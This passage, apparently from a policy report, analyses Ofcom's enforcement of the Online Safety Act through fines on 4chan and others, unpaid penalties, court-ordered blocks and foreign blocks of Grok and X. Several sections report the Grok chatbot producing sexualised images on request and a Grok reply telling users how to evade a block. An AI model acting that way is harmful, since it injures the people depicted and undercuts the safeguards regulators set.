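The last figure is above the £18 million cap for a small company. In this example, no lawful fine can deter the site once the chance of collection drops to about 3.3%. A proportionate fine would stop deterring it at a much higher chance of collection, because Ofcom could hardly justify a £6 million fine for a saving of £300,000.

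Even this condition overstates how well large fines deter, because it treats the chance of collection as separate from the size of the fine. A company can't lose more than Ofcom can seize. If Ofcom can seize only £50,000, a fine of £10 million costs the company the same as a fine of £50,000, and the condition becomes *p* × £50,000 > *G*. If Ofcom can seize nothing, the left side is zero whatever the size of the fine. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful.

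The calculation is different for a large company with assets in the UK. Suppose it gains £50 million by leaving its systems as they are, the chance of a fine is 50% and the chance of collection is 95%. Any fine above about £105 million would then deter it, and under the current cap Ofcom could impose one that large on a company with £3 billion in qualifying revenue. If the cap were £18 million, the expected loss would be at most £8.6 million, and the company would do better to leave its systems unchanged and pay any fine. Meta's case therefore matters far more for deterring large companies than small ones.

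The condition leaves out legal fees, bad publicity, nervous advertisers and the chance of another fine next year, all of which may make compliance more attractive. It also leaves out what a company that enjoys a public fight may gain from defying Ofcom, beyond the money it saves. A regulator can rarely measure *p* or *G* accurately, so the formula is more useful for finding the weak point in a threat than for calculating the correct fine. With small foreign companies, the weak point is usually *c*.

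### The hamster and the half-million pounds

The American message board 4chan is the best example of a company that openly ignores fines. According to Katten's *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom began by offering 4chan an introductory meeting on 27 March 2025 and again on 8 April, but 4chan didn't respond.

Ofcom then demanded 4chan's assessment of the risks from illegal content and a figure for its qualifying worldwide revenue. 4chan provided neither. Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June and issued a provisional notice on 13 August. Two weeks later 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court.

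On 13 October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring the two demands, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued ruling in its investigation into 4chan Community Support*. It added £100 for each further day without a response, up to 60 days, for a maximum of £26,000. If the daily penalty began the next day, it ended in mid-December, and further delay no longer increased what 4chan owed under the decision.

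The case took Ofcom little effort to prove, because it only had to show that it had sent valid demands and received no answers. It imposed the fine four months after opening the investigation. But the penalty was very small for a site of 4chan's size, and the daily penalty was limited to 60 days, so a company could wait for it to end. Ofcom would have done better to let the daily penalty run for longer, or to have the next case ready when it stopped.

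The next fines came on 19 March 2026. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026) lists three of them:

| Breach | Fine | Daily penalty if not fixed by 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| No effective age checks | £450,000 | £500 |
| No assessment of the risk from illegal content | £50,000 | £200 |
| Terms of service that didn't explain how the site protects people from illegal content | £20,000 | £100 |
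| **Total** | **£520,000** | **£800** |

The total was 26 times the October fine. Ofcom had moved from penalising unanswered questions to enforcing the safety duties, and the penalty over age checks made up nearly all of the increase. By then the company also had a record of breaches, which counts against it under the guidelines.

4chan responded to Ofcom with a cartoon of a hamster. *US forum 4chan mocks UK watchdog as a giant hamster* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the company said it wouldn't comply and questioned whether anyone could enforce Ofcom's orders in the US. The refusal mattered much more than the cartoon because it showed Ofcom that the missing age checks were deliberate.

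4chan hadn't paid these fines by 6 October 2026. Ofcom said that only two companies had paid and that their fines totalled £135,000. It didn't name them, but 4chan owed several times that amount.

Fining 4chan seems to have been of some use, though some people will see the case as proof that it was pointless, or even harmful because every unpaid fine shows other sites that Ofcom is weak. The findings of breach are on record, Ofcom can use them if it goes to court for a stronger measure, and 4chan can no longer say that nobody told it what was wrong. But 4chan had already ignored one fine for five months by the time it drew the hamster, and repeated fines will add little unless Ofcom either finds money to seize or moves on to a different sanction.

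### What Ofcom has collected

Ofcom's latest totals are 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. In March, it had issued 16 fines against six companies, worth nearly £4 million. Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's group director for online safety, reported the latest totals in a letter to a House of Lords committee on 6 October 2026 (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*).

At most about 1.9% of the total fined was collected (£135,000 ÷ £7,000,000), although two of the 11 companies, or 18%, had paid. The percentage is lower by value because those two companies had received small fines, averaging £67,500, compared with more than £630,000 across all 11.

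A few of the unpaid fines were also very recent. The provider that Ofcom fined £730,000 on 4 September had until at least 1 October to pay. That fine is about a tenth of the total. Most of the rest was older, though, and Griffiths didn't suggest that the money would arrive soon.

The 1.9% figure is not a good estimate of the chance that a company like X or Meta would pay, because Ofcom's early cases were mostly against small services that posed particular risks. The vast majority of these services were based overseas, and companies like these are the hardest to collect from.

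A large company also has more to lose by refusing to pay. It may have offices, bank accounts and customers in the UK, and its lawyers and auditors will want to deal with an unpaid legal debt. Ofcom's earlier case against Fenix, the British company behind OnlyFans, is encouraging. In March 2025 Ofcom fined Fenix £1.05 million, under older rules for video-sharing services, for giving it inaccurate information about age checks. Fenix accepted the findings in return for a 30% reduction.

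But nobody has tested this under the Online Safety Act yet. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, which is reasonable but unproven. A large company can also afford to appeal, and X's long fight over a fairly small penalty in Australia suggests that some will. With such a company, Ofcom's main risk is probably that it waits several years for the money, rather than that it never collects it.

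### Recovering the debt

To collect an unpaid fine in England and Wales, Ofcom first has to ask a court to make it recoverable like an ordinary court debt, even if the company has a London office. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) describes this as "relatively straightforward" if the company has assets in the UK. Once it has a judgment, Ofcom can get orders that let bailiffs seize and sell the company's property.

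An internet company may own little in Britain beyond desks and laptops, but English courts can also order someone who owes a debtor money to pay the creditor instead. This could help collect a fine from a social network, because British advertisers may owe it money, and would also help with a site that keeps a balance with a British payment company.

Ofcom should check which company owns the assets while it is preparing the provisional notice, because a fine on the wrong company may bring in very little. X's duties fall on X Internet Unlimited Company, which is registered in Ireland. A British company in the same group doesn't automatically owe the Irish company's debts, even if the two share a brand and an owner. Ofcom would have to find assets that belong to the Irish company, or make the British company jointly liable before the fine becomes final.

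If the provider has no assets in the UK, Ofcom has to do roughly the following:

1. Find out who owns and runs the company. Some providers register in places that publish very little about this, and Ofcom says some have done so deliberately.
2. Find assets in a country whose courts might help. Ofcom often needs foreign law enforcement agencies or private investigators for this.
3. Find someone on whom it can formally serve the court papers.
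4. Persuade the foreign court to recognise the British judgment.

Each step can fail. If Ofcom had an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing all four would be about 13%. The fourth step is especially hard in the US, where many regulated services are based. Most American states have a standard law for enforcing foreign judgments about money, but it excludes fines and other penalties, so Ofcom probably couldn't use it against 4chan, though a British company that had won a contract dispute with 4chan could.

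It also makes little financial sense to spend £100,000 on investigators and foreign lawyers to recover £26,000. Ofcom may still want to do it occasionally, because other companies will notice if it seizes money from a site that seemed untouchable. It should choose a case with identifiable owners and a cooperative foreign court, even if other companies owe more. Ofcom says it has begun work on recovering the debts of every company that missed its deadline, but it hasn't announced a successful seizure.

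Ofcom can't ask a court to block a site just because its provider hasn't paid a fine, so a provider that fixes the breach and keeps its money abroad may never have to pay.

### Do fines change conduct?

A fine can work even if the company never pays it, because its purpose is to get companies to comply. The pornography provider that Ofcom fined in September introduced age checks as Ofcom announced the penalty. Its £730,000 fine was still unpaid on 6 October, when the only two fines that companies had paid totalled far less than that. If Ofcom could get either the money or the age checks, the age checks would benefit children more.

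It is hard to tell how much the fine contributed. The company had known about the investigation for some time, and would already have learned from the provisional notice what Ofcom planned to do. Itai Tech blocked UK visitors soon after Ofcom opened its case and well before any payment was due. Both companies may have reacted more to the prospect of enforcement than to the penalty itself.

Many companies also complied without a fine. By March 2026, nearly 80% of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK had age checks, according to Ofcom, although it had fined only six companies under the whole Act. Some may have feared being fined next. Others may simply have decided to obey a new law, or worried about losing their payment providers. These figures don't show how much each reason mattered.

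Better evidence on whether fines influence other companies comes from American paper mills. In 2005, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward published a study of mills whose permits limited the pollution they could release into water. They used the mills' own regular pollution reports to see what happened after a state's regulator fined one of them. In the year after an additional fine, the violation rate among the state's mills fell by about two-thirds. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, meaning that mills it hadn't fined also improved. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

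This is a large effect, though violations were rare to start with. If mills had been breaking their limits in 3% of months, a two-thirds fall would take them to 1%. In a second paper, published in 2008, Shimshack and Ward found that even mills already well within their limits tended to cut pollution further when the regulator fined somebody, possibly because pollution varies from week to week and a mill needs a margin of safety to avoid violations. An online service might similarly remove suspected illegal images faster than its target requires.

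The study is probably the strongest support for fining one company to influence others, and its results fit the chain-store game. But regulators don't impose fines at random, and a state that starts fining mills may also be increasing inspections. The study could only partly control for this.

The bigger difficulty is applying the result to websites. A paper mill can't quickly move to another country, and its owner knows that an American court can make it pay. The other mills learned that they would have to pay for violations, but a small foreign site that watches 4chan may conclude that it can break the rules without paying. Large companies might respond to an Ofcom fine more like the mills did, but only once Ofcom has fined a company they consider similar to themselves.

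The 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues found the most consistent effects from combined interventions. Results for punishment alone were mixed, while regular inspections together with advice or education looked promising. The studies covered very different offences and industries, so fines may have worked well in some cases despite the mixed overall results. Even so, fining a company and doing nothing else is one of the less dependable approaches.

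Clearview AI shows what can happen when large fines meet a company that doesn't need the market. The American firm collected billions of photographs from the internet, without asking the people in them, and built a facial recognition tool that it sells mainly to police. European data protection authorities decided that this was illegal and imposed some very large penalties:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
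|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| UK | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not obeying the first decision | April 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU penalties add up to €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of them. The company said that it had no office or customers in the EU and that European law therefore didn't apply. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and "unenforceable". France imposed its second penalty after Clearview had failed to show that it was following the first order. In response to Clearview's conduct, the Dutch authority looked into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

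In the UK, Clearview appealed, and a tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, ruling that the law didn't cover a company serving only foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal largely reversed this decision in October 2025 and sent the case back. More than three years after the ICO imposed the fine, the case was still unresolved. Clearview had engaged with the British legal system, but this hadn't led it to pay any money or delete any photographs.

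Clearview did change its business after a lawsuit in the US. Civil liberties groups had sued it in Illinois under the state's biometric data law, and in May 2022 it agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. The settlement included no large fine, but Clearview's business was in the US, and an Illinois court could enforce the agreement.

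## Cutting off a service's income or access through the courts

A provider that ignores a fine still depends on other companies, such as those that process its payments, sell its advertising space, list it in an app store or give people internet access to its site. Sections 144 to 147 of the Online Safety Act let Ofcom ask a court to order those companies to stop. These business disruption measures can work even if the provider never responds to Ofcom. By early December 2026 Ofcom had not announced an application for any, though they look like the natural next step against a site such as 4chan.

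### The four orders

A service restriction order under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* cuts off a service's income or publicity. It binds companies that supply an "ancillary service", which the Act defines as anything that helps to provide the regulated service, directly or indirectly, or that displays or promotes its content. The Act's examples are payment services, search engines, social networks that carry the service's content, and advertising technology.

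Only Ofcom can apply, so a victim can't. Ofcom must show that the provider has failed in a duty and that the failure is continuing. It must also show one of these:

- the provider has not taken a step that a confirmation decision ordered;
- the provider has not paid a fine for the failure, in a case where the decision ordered no steps;
- the provider would probably ignore a confirmation decision if it received one;
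- the harm is so serious that Ofcom shouldn't wait for the usual procedure to finish.

A separate route applies to a platform that ignores a notice about terrorist or child abuse content. Under either route, the judge must decide that the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk. The judge must also consider the rights of the provider, the companies the order would bind and the service's UK users. An order can apply to companies abroad and force a payment firm to end a contract. It must have an end date and, as far as possible, affect only the service's operation in the UK.

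An access restriction order, under section 146, requires companies that control how people reach the service, such as internet providers and app stores, to cut off access to it. Ofcom must prove everything it would need for a service restriction order. It must also show that cutting off income and publicity has failed to prevent significant harm, or probably would, so access orders come last. Unlike a payment ban, a block stops people from reading all of the service's lawful posts.

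Ofcom doesn't always have to try the milder order first. If volunteers run a forum without advertising or subscriptions, it has no income to cut, so Ofcom could go straight to a block. It would still have to explain why removing the forum from search results wouldn't be enough.

Each order has an interim form for urgent cases. Under section 145 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom needs to show only that a breach is likely, but the risk must be too serious for it to wait for proof. The court must also see prima facie grounds to think a full application would succeed. For interim access restriction orders, section 147 also requires that milder measures have failed or probably would.

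| Order | Who it binds | The breach | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service restriction (section 144) | Payment firms, advertising companies, search engines and other suppliers | Proved and continuing | Proportionate to the risk of harm in the UK |
| Interim service restriction (section 145) | The same | Likely | Too serious to wait; a full application looks likely to succeed |
| Access restriction (section 146) | Internet providers and app stores | Proved and continuing | Milder orders have failed or probably would; proportionate to the risk of significant harm |
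| Interim access restriction (section 147) | The same | Likely | Both the urgency test and the test about milder orders |

The government regards these orders as "sanctions of last resort". Narayan (2026) used that phrase in April in *Internet*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about Ofcom's ability to use the interim orders. Narayan said that the government fully supported Ofcom in using all its powers, but gave no example of an order.

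### The suicide forum

Ofcom came closest to seeking a block in the case of an online suicide forum reportedly linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. Ofcom does not name the forum or its provider. It opened the investigation, its first under the Act, on 9 April 2025, about three weeks after the illegal content duties took effect (*Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum*, 2025).

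The provider operates from the US and repeatedly said that British rules didn't apply to it, but on 1 July 2025 it introduced a geoblock to refuse visitors who appeared to be in the UK. Ofcom accepts a geoblock as an alternative to safety measures if the service maintains it and doesn't help people avoid it. The forum's landing page at first told UK visitors about ways around the block, and the provider removed that information after Ofcom contacted it. A chatbot could cause its provider the same problem if it gave UK users advice like Grok's "Still here!" reply about Malaysia.

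In November the charity Samaritans found a mirror site, a copy of the forum at another address. Ofcom (2025) confirmed that people in the UK could open the copy without a VPN until at least 12.18pm on 6 November, two days after the charity sent its evidence. The copy then went offline. On 6 January 2026 Ofcom warned the provider that it was prepared to seek a court order, and on 27 February it issued a provisional notice.

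Ofcom (2026) fined the provider £950,000 on 13 May. It had found illegal material on the forum throughout the investigation, some of which the provider had pinned or reposted. It had also found that registered users in the UK could still log in without a VPN. Ofcom gave the provider ten working days to comply and said it was preparing an application to have internet companies block the site.

The forum then closed the login route. On 20 July, with the fine still unpaid, Ofcom announced that it had exhausted "all possible legal routes" under the Act. A court can order a block only if a breach is continuing, and Ofcom could not identify any further change that would materially reduce UK access without affecting users worldwide. People with VPNs could still get in, as could a very small number of existing members, for technical reasons that didn't seem to be the provider's doing. Ofcom had considered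 asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum lifted its geoblock, but concluded that the Act provided no way to get one.

Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* that campaigners condemned the decision. After 15 months of enforcement, the people who ran the forum still controlled whether anyone in Britain could read it. A court-ordered block would have been about as easy to evade as the geoblock, because a VPN gets round both. The main benefit of an order would have been to take control of the block away from the provider, which can lift its own geoblock at any time but not a block that British internet companies operate.

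Ofcom also made some progress without a court. After its investigation, major search engines removed links to the forum. Ofcom also wrote to internet providers to confirm that its guidance on net neutrality, the principle that they should treat all traffic equally, doesn't stop them from using content filters to block suicide material. These filters help only in homes that use them, but neither step required proof of a continuing breach.

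Ofcom probably could have applied for an order earlier. In November 2025 it had verified evidence that the geoblock was failing on a site that posed a risk of death, which is the kind of emergency interim orders seem designed for. By 13 May it had formally found a continuing breach, and the Act lets it apply in a serious enough case without waiting to see whether the provider complies. Ofcom chose to wait, which was fair to the provider but gave it time to end the breach.

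A judge might have refused an order anyway once the forum had closed the login route. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October that Ofcom wouldn't take "stupid risk profiles on key legal cases". Losing the first application would have hurt later ones, but companies have less reason to fear a power Ofcom has never tried to use.

### What Ofcom wants changed

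In October, Griffiths gave a House of Lords committee five suggested changes. The most important would remove the need for a continuing breach, so a court could make an order in advance against a service that had blocked UK users or gone offline but could easily return. This would have solved the problem with the suicide forum. It would also matter in other cases, because services commonly respond to enforcement by geoblocking. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom contacted 25 high-risk services in a programme opened in September 2026, and several of them blocked UK users. Ofcom has closed earlier cases but continues to check whether the services become available again.

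There is good precedent for advance orders, since English courts can forbid someone to repeat a wrong that has stopped if there is a real risk of repetition. But such an injunction normally binds the wrongdoer, whereas a block binds internet companies and affects readers. It seems reasonable to allow advance orders only against a provider that has already committed a serious breach and has failed to maintain its geoblock. The order could stay dormant until Ofcom shows or certifies to the court that the service is available again.

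Ofcom also wants the power to seek a court order solely because a fine is unpaid. At the moment, a site can introduce age checks, ignore its fine and keep earning money in the UK. The change would give such a site a strong reason to pay. It would have much less effect on a site that already blocks UK users, because a court-ordered block would not reduce its income.

Ofcom doesn't need this change to act against a provider that is still in breach. If 4chan still has no effective age checks, for example, Ofcom already has grounds to go to court because 4chan hasn't taken the steps it ordered in March. It isn't clear why Ofcom hasn't done so, and it would be easier to argue for wider powers if it had tried the existing ones.

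The third suggestion would make interim orders easier to get. Griffiths told the committee that proving a likely breach takes nearly as much evidence as a full order requires. Under the proposal, Ofcom could apply for one if the case was urgent, there was a risk of serious harm to the public interest, and Ofcom had grounds to suspect a breach. Grounds to suspect a breach require much less evidence than Ofcom needs even for a provisional notice.

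Ofcom would also like it made clear in law that a court can make a "dynamic" order, which Ofcom could extend to mirror sites without another hearing. English judges already make similar orders in copyright cases. A 2011 order against the piracy site Newzbin2 covered other addresses whose main purpose was to give access to it. Without such an order, Ofcom has to go back to court to block a new domain name, which a forum can buy in minutes.

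Griffiths's last idea was to let Ofcom order a provider to take temporary action in an urgent case without first going to a judge. The European Commission has a similar power under the Digital Services Act. With such a power, Ofcom could have told X in January 2026 to switch off Grok's image editing for a few weeks while it investigated. The power would be useful against a company that generally obeys legal orders, but the suicide forum could have ignored such an order.

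### Legal certainty and free expression

Smith's concern about predictable law extends to users as well as companies, because a company trying to satisfy Ofcom may restrict its users' speech. Ofcom enforces a flexible law, and Smith regards procedural safeguards as necessary in return for that flexibility. They slow Ofcom down, but they also protect people if it misreads the law.

This objection is strongest against the lower interim threshold and the urgent power on Ofcom's list, because either could deprive a provider of its income based on a suspicion. A large network would survive a month without payments, but a small forum might close for good even if it later won its case. Smith cites the government's estimate that the Act covers 25,000 UK providers, 80% of which have fewer than ten employees. A power that Parliament wrote with a suicide forum in mind would also apply to these providers.

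Section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998 normally stops a court from restraining publication before trial unless the applicant is likely to win. Ofcom would be asking for a lower standard than a person usually has to meet to stop a newspaper story. Ofcom could reasonably reply that delay matters more when a site encourages suicide than when a newspaper embarrasses someone. That supports a lower standard for risks to life and child sexual abuse material, but not for every duty in the Online Safety Act.

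The objection is weaker against dynamic orders, which don't change what a provider has to do. The main risk is that Ofcom adds the wrong site to an order, such as an archive or a parody with similar branding. Ofcom could reduce this risk by publishing each addition and giving site owners a quick way to challenge it.

The existing orders are meant to prevent harm, but a site whose provider owes money may now comply and be causing none. Blocking it would cut off lawful users over someone else's debt. It would be fairer to let Ofcom seek only service restriction orders over unpaid debts, so that it could interrupt a debtor's UK payments but not block its site.

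Blocks can also affect people who have no connection to the dispute. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court ordered a block on one website for insulting the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The authorities blocked all of Google Sites, which hosted the website, and a doctoral student lost access to his own academic site. The European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his freedom of expression.

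Platforms may also overreact to a threat even if no order is made. Irandoost and Parry, in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, describe BBC findings that X restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies. X removed the warning only after the BBC contacted it. This case involved the Act's duties to children, not blocking, but a company that feared losing the whole UK market would have even more reason to restrict lawful posts.

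### Three countries block Grok

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted much faster than Ofcom in January 2026, and none of them needed a judge's approval to block Grok. Indonesia imposed a temporary block on 10 January, about two weeks after sexualised images started to spread on X, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's communications regulator had already written to X and xAI, and complained that their replies relied mainly on users to report harmful images. The Philippines announced a block in the middle of the month.

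The blocks kept people from opening the standalone Grok website in the normal way, but they didn't cover X, where eWeek found that the chatbot was still replying to users. An internet provider can block a separate website fairly easily, but it can't block only Grok's replies on X because encryption hides which posts someone is reading. To stop those replies, the governments would have had to block all of X or get X to stop them.

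The blocks therefore left the version that had started the scandal available, and a VPN would get round even the website block.

The restrictions didn't last long. The Philippines announced on 21 January that it would restore access, after the company agreed to remove image-manipulation tools that raised concerns about child safety. Malaysia lifted its restrictions on 23 January, saying X had introduced the additional safeguards it wanted. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X sent a letter describing the steps it would take. Indonesian officials said they would keep checking and could reinstate the block if they found more violations.

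Grok's behaviour elsewhere suggests that the company only partly kept these promises. Reuters reporters tested the chatbot again on 27 and 28 January, after Malaysia had lifted its block. It produced sexualised images in response to 29 of 43 requests (67%), down from 45 of 55 (82%) in mid-January. The reporters were in the US and the UK, so their results don't show what the chatbot would do for someone in Jakarta. Still, all three governments had relied heavily on the company's account of its safeguards, and the results suggest they should have tested the product before restoring access.

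The effect of the blocks is hard to determine because several authorities were pressing X when it limited Grok's image editing on 14 January. The blocks probably helped by showing that a government was willing to do more than send written demands.

### Brazil suspends X

Brazil went further in 2024 and blocked X entirely. The dispute began when Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered X to remove accounts he accused of spreading disinformation and threatening democracy. X called the orders censorship and complained that many of them were secret. It closed its Brazilian office on 17 August, saying that Moraes had threatened its local representative with arrest.

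Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative, and when it didn't, he ordered internet providers on 30 August to block the service. He set a fine of R$50,000 a day (about $9,000 at the time) for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. He also told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but withdrew that instruction the same day. A panel of five judges, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension three days later.

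X owed fines but had little money the court could seize, so Moraes froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on the grounds that Starlink and X belonged to the same economic group. Starlink briefly refused to block X until its accounts were unfrozen, then complied. On 13 September the court transferred R$18.35 million from the accounts of X and Starlink to the government.

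This was an effective but questionable way to collect the money. Although Musk controlled both companies, Starlink's parent had other shareholders, and Starlink hadn't been accused of refusing to remove the posts. Ofcom would have to give a company in Starlink's position notice and a chance to respond before making it jointly liable for a fine.

On 18 September X became available to many Brazilians again after it started using the network company Cloudflare, which changed the internet addresses that providers had been blocking. X said this was inadvertent. Moraes threatened to fine it R$5 million for each day it stayed available, and the company soon began to comply. It named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid its remaining fines. The payments totalled R$28.6 million, or about $5.2 million. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, 39 days after ordering it.

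X had met all of the court's public demands, but some 20 million Brazilians who had done nothing wrong had lost a service that many used for news and work. An ordinary reader who used a VPN to reach X risked a larger daily fine than 4chan faced in Britain. The suspension also came shortly before local elections, when access to political discussion matters more than usual.

### What the blocks achieved

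| | UK suicide forum | Grok in South-East Asia | X in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Geoblock after 12 weeks; no court order after 15 months | About two weeks after the images began to spread | Two days after the judge's final demand |
| Leakage | VPN users, a few existing members and, for a time, a mirror site | VPN users, and Grok's account on X | VPN users, and X's return through Cloudflare |
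| Ordinary users affected | The forum's UK members | Users of the standalone Grok, for roughly one to three weeks | About 20 million people, for 39 days |
| Concessions | A geoblock, but no payment | Promises of safeguards, which apparently worked only partly | A local representative, blocked accounts and full payment |

The authorities that acted fastest had the fewest checks on their decisions. In South-East Asia the government could act directly, and in Brazil one judge made the demands and ordered the punishment. Ofcom could not copy either approach without removing the independent judge who must approve a British order. It could still move faster by preparing its evidence while it waits for the provider to answer.

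Users found ways around every block, so evasion doesn't seem to explain which blocks won concessions. A company still loses most of its audience if only determined users get around a block. Brazil's demands were also easier to check. A court can confirm in a day whether X has named a representative, blocked a particular account or paid a fine, but finding out whether a chatbot has stopped making sexual images takes repeated tests. A promise to "improve safeguards" is therefore a poor reason to lift a block.

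Three cases can't establish a general rule, and X had commercial reasons to return to Brazil that a suicide forum lacks in Britain. But the cases do suggest that a regulator should decide exactly what a company must do to end a block before imposing it. For an image tool, the regulator might require the company to switch the tool off until an outside tester finds that it refuses nearly all of a fixed set of illegal requests.

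### Choosing a sanction for a chatbot inside a network

Suppose Ofcom has proved that a chatbot on a large social network is producing illegal intimate images, and the provider has done nothing about it. Ofcom could try to have the image tool disabled, cut the network's revenue or have the whole network blocked.

The numbers in this example are invented. The network has 20 million UK users, of whom 200,000 use the image tool and 4,000 use it to make illegal images. A quarter of those 4,000 would use a VPN to get round any measure limited to the UK.

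| | Disable the image tool in the UK | Block the network in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers stopped | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Lawful users affected | 196,000 lose one feature | 19,996,000 lose the network |
| Lawful users affected for each abuser stopped | 65 | 6,665 |

Blocking the network stops no more abusers but affects about 100 times as many lawful users, and each of them loses far more. A block would also stop most people in the UK from seeing illegal images that users abroad had made, an advantage the table leaves out. But those images would remain online elsewhere, and a British woman without a VPN could no longer look for pictures of herself or easily report them.

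Disabling Grok's image tool is the best place to start. Ofcom can order this in a confirmation decision, without going to court first, if it is needed for compliance. The order should name the feature precisely, because "Grok" could also mean the account's harmless text replies. X showed in January that it could change what Grok did with photographs within days.

If the provider refuses, a service restriction order might still cover the feature. xAI supplies Grok to X, and the Act's definition of an ancillary service includes one that helps provide only part of a regulated service. Ofcom could argue that xAI therefore provides an ancillary service, and ask the court to order it to withdraw Grok's image tools from X in the UK. Nobody has tested this argument. X could answer that Grok is part of its own service, and xAI, which shares an owner with X, might be no more willing to obey. But disobeying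 a court order would be contempt of court, a much more serious step for xAI than ignoring a letter from Ofcom.

Cutting revenue would work only by changing the owner's mind, since it wouldn't directly stop any images. An order against payment companies could prevent X from selling subscriptions in the UK. This would target the image tool most closely if only subscribers could use it, as was the case on X after the first curbs in January. An order against advertising companies would be broader, but X sells much of its advertising itself. Such an order would also deprive British businesses that had done nothing wrong of a place to advertise.

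A rich owner might accept those losses. Under the Act, this would strengthen the case for a block, because Ofcom would have evidence that a milder order was insufficient. The judge would still have to consider whether cutting off millions of people over one feature was proportionate.

Before asking for a full block, Ofcom could ask the court to order British app stores to remove X's app. Ofcom would have to meet the stricter test because app stores count as access facilities. People who already had the app could generally keep using it, and anyone could use the website. The company would lose new users and might find it hard to update the app. This would put more pressure on X than a payment ban while leaving most of its users connected.

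A full block would make sense only if the provider had refused to disable the tool, the milder orders had failed or clearly would fail, and the images were still causing serious harm. Ofcom should then ask for a short order, perhaps four weeks, and tell the court which change by the provider would end it sooner. If the provider disabled the tool in the second week, Ofcom could test the service and ask the judge to lift the block, even if the provider had not apologised and its chatbot was still rude.

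Internet providers could block the standalone Grok's website without affecting X, as three countries showed, but the Act doesn't currently let Ofcom act against the illegal images the chatbot creates in private sessions. Ofcom's legal power is clearest over the version of Grok in X, which is the hardest to block separately. If the planned regulations bring standalone chatbots under the Act with the same enforcement powers, Ofcom could seek a much narrower block for them than it could for X.

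## Enforcing against a provider backed by a foreign government

A British court can order British internet companies to block a website even if the website's own government objects. But Ofcom depends partly on the United States for much of what else it might want from an American company. American courts can refuse to enforce its fines, American law may let the company sue it, and the American government can retaliate against Britain or against individual officials. A company that expects this protection has less reason to fear Ofcom and may gain from publicizing the dispute.

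### The lawsuit in Washington

On 27 August 2025, 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in the federal district court in Washington. They asked the court to declare, in effect, that Ofcom couldn't enforce the Online Safety Act against them (Covington, *4chan and Kiwi Farms Ask Federal US Court to Declare Unenforceability*, 2025).

The companies argued, among other things, that Ofcom should have sent its demands under the US-UK Mutual Legal Assistance Treaty, which routes requests through the Home Office and the US Attorney General. Ofcom had emailed the demands, as the British Act allows. The treaty covers criminal matters, as Taylor Wessing's *4chan and KiwiFarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025) points out, and Ofcom hadn't charged anyone with a crime. The companies' best answer was that Ofcom had warned of prosecution and prison in its notice.

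4chan clearly knew what Ofcom wanted but disputed that Ofcom's demands had legal effect. After the first fine, 4chan's lawyer thanked Ofcom for several dozen pages of "legally void correspondence" and said they would make excellent bedding for a pet hamster, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*.

The companies also said Ofcom had violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech; the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches; and the Fifth, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. The First Amendment restricts American governments and doesn't stop Parliament from making rules for Britain. It becomes relevant if Ofcom asks an American court, which it also binds, to collect a fine.

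Even then, the First Amendment argument is much better against some of 4chan's fines than others. American judges have already considered duties that resemble the ones Ofcom enforced in March 2026:

| Breach | Fine | Closest American ruling |
|---|---|---|
| No effective age checks | £450,000 | The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for pornography in 2025 |
| No assessment of the risk from illegal content | £50,000 | In 2024 an appeals court found that California probably couldn't make companies assess the risk of children seeing harmful content |
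| Inadequate terms of service | £20,000 | In 2024 the same court found that California probably couldn't make platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, in a case X brought |

Age checks account for about 87% of the total, so most of the money relates to a duty that American states can impose in some form. The comparison isn't exact, because the Texas law applies only to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, and 4chan might fall below that threshold.

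Finally, the companies relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law that stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. This argument seems weak against an information notice, because asking a company for its risk assessment doesn't make it responsible for anyone's post. It would be stronger against a fine for leaving posts up. Section 230 may not help xAI much with Grok's images, since it protects companies only from liability for content somebody else provided, and xAI's own model made the images.

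### Ofcom's immunity

Ofcom's main reply was that the court couldn't hear the case, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally prevents people from suing foreign governments or their agencies in American courts. Ofcom announced in November 2025 that it would rely on this law, and filed its motion to dismiss on 1 December. It compared itself to the American communications regulator, which nobody could sue in London over a regulatory dispute. It also argued that Kiwi Farms had nothing to sue about, because the site had blocked British users and Ofcom had suspended its inquiry.

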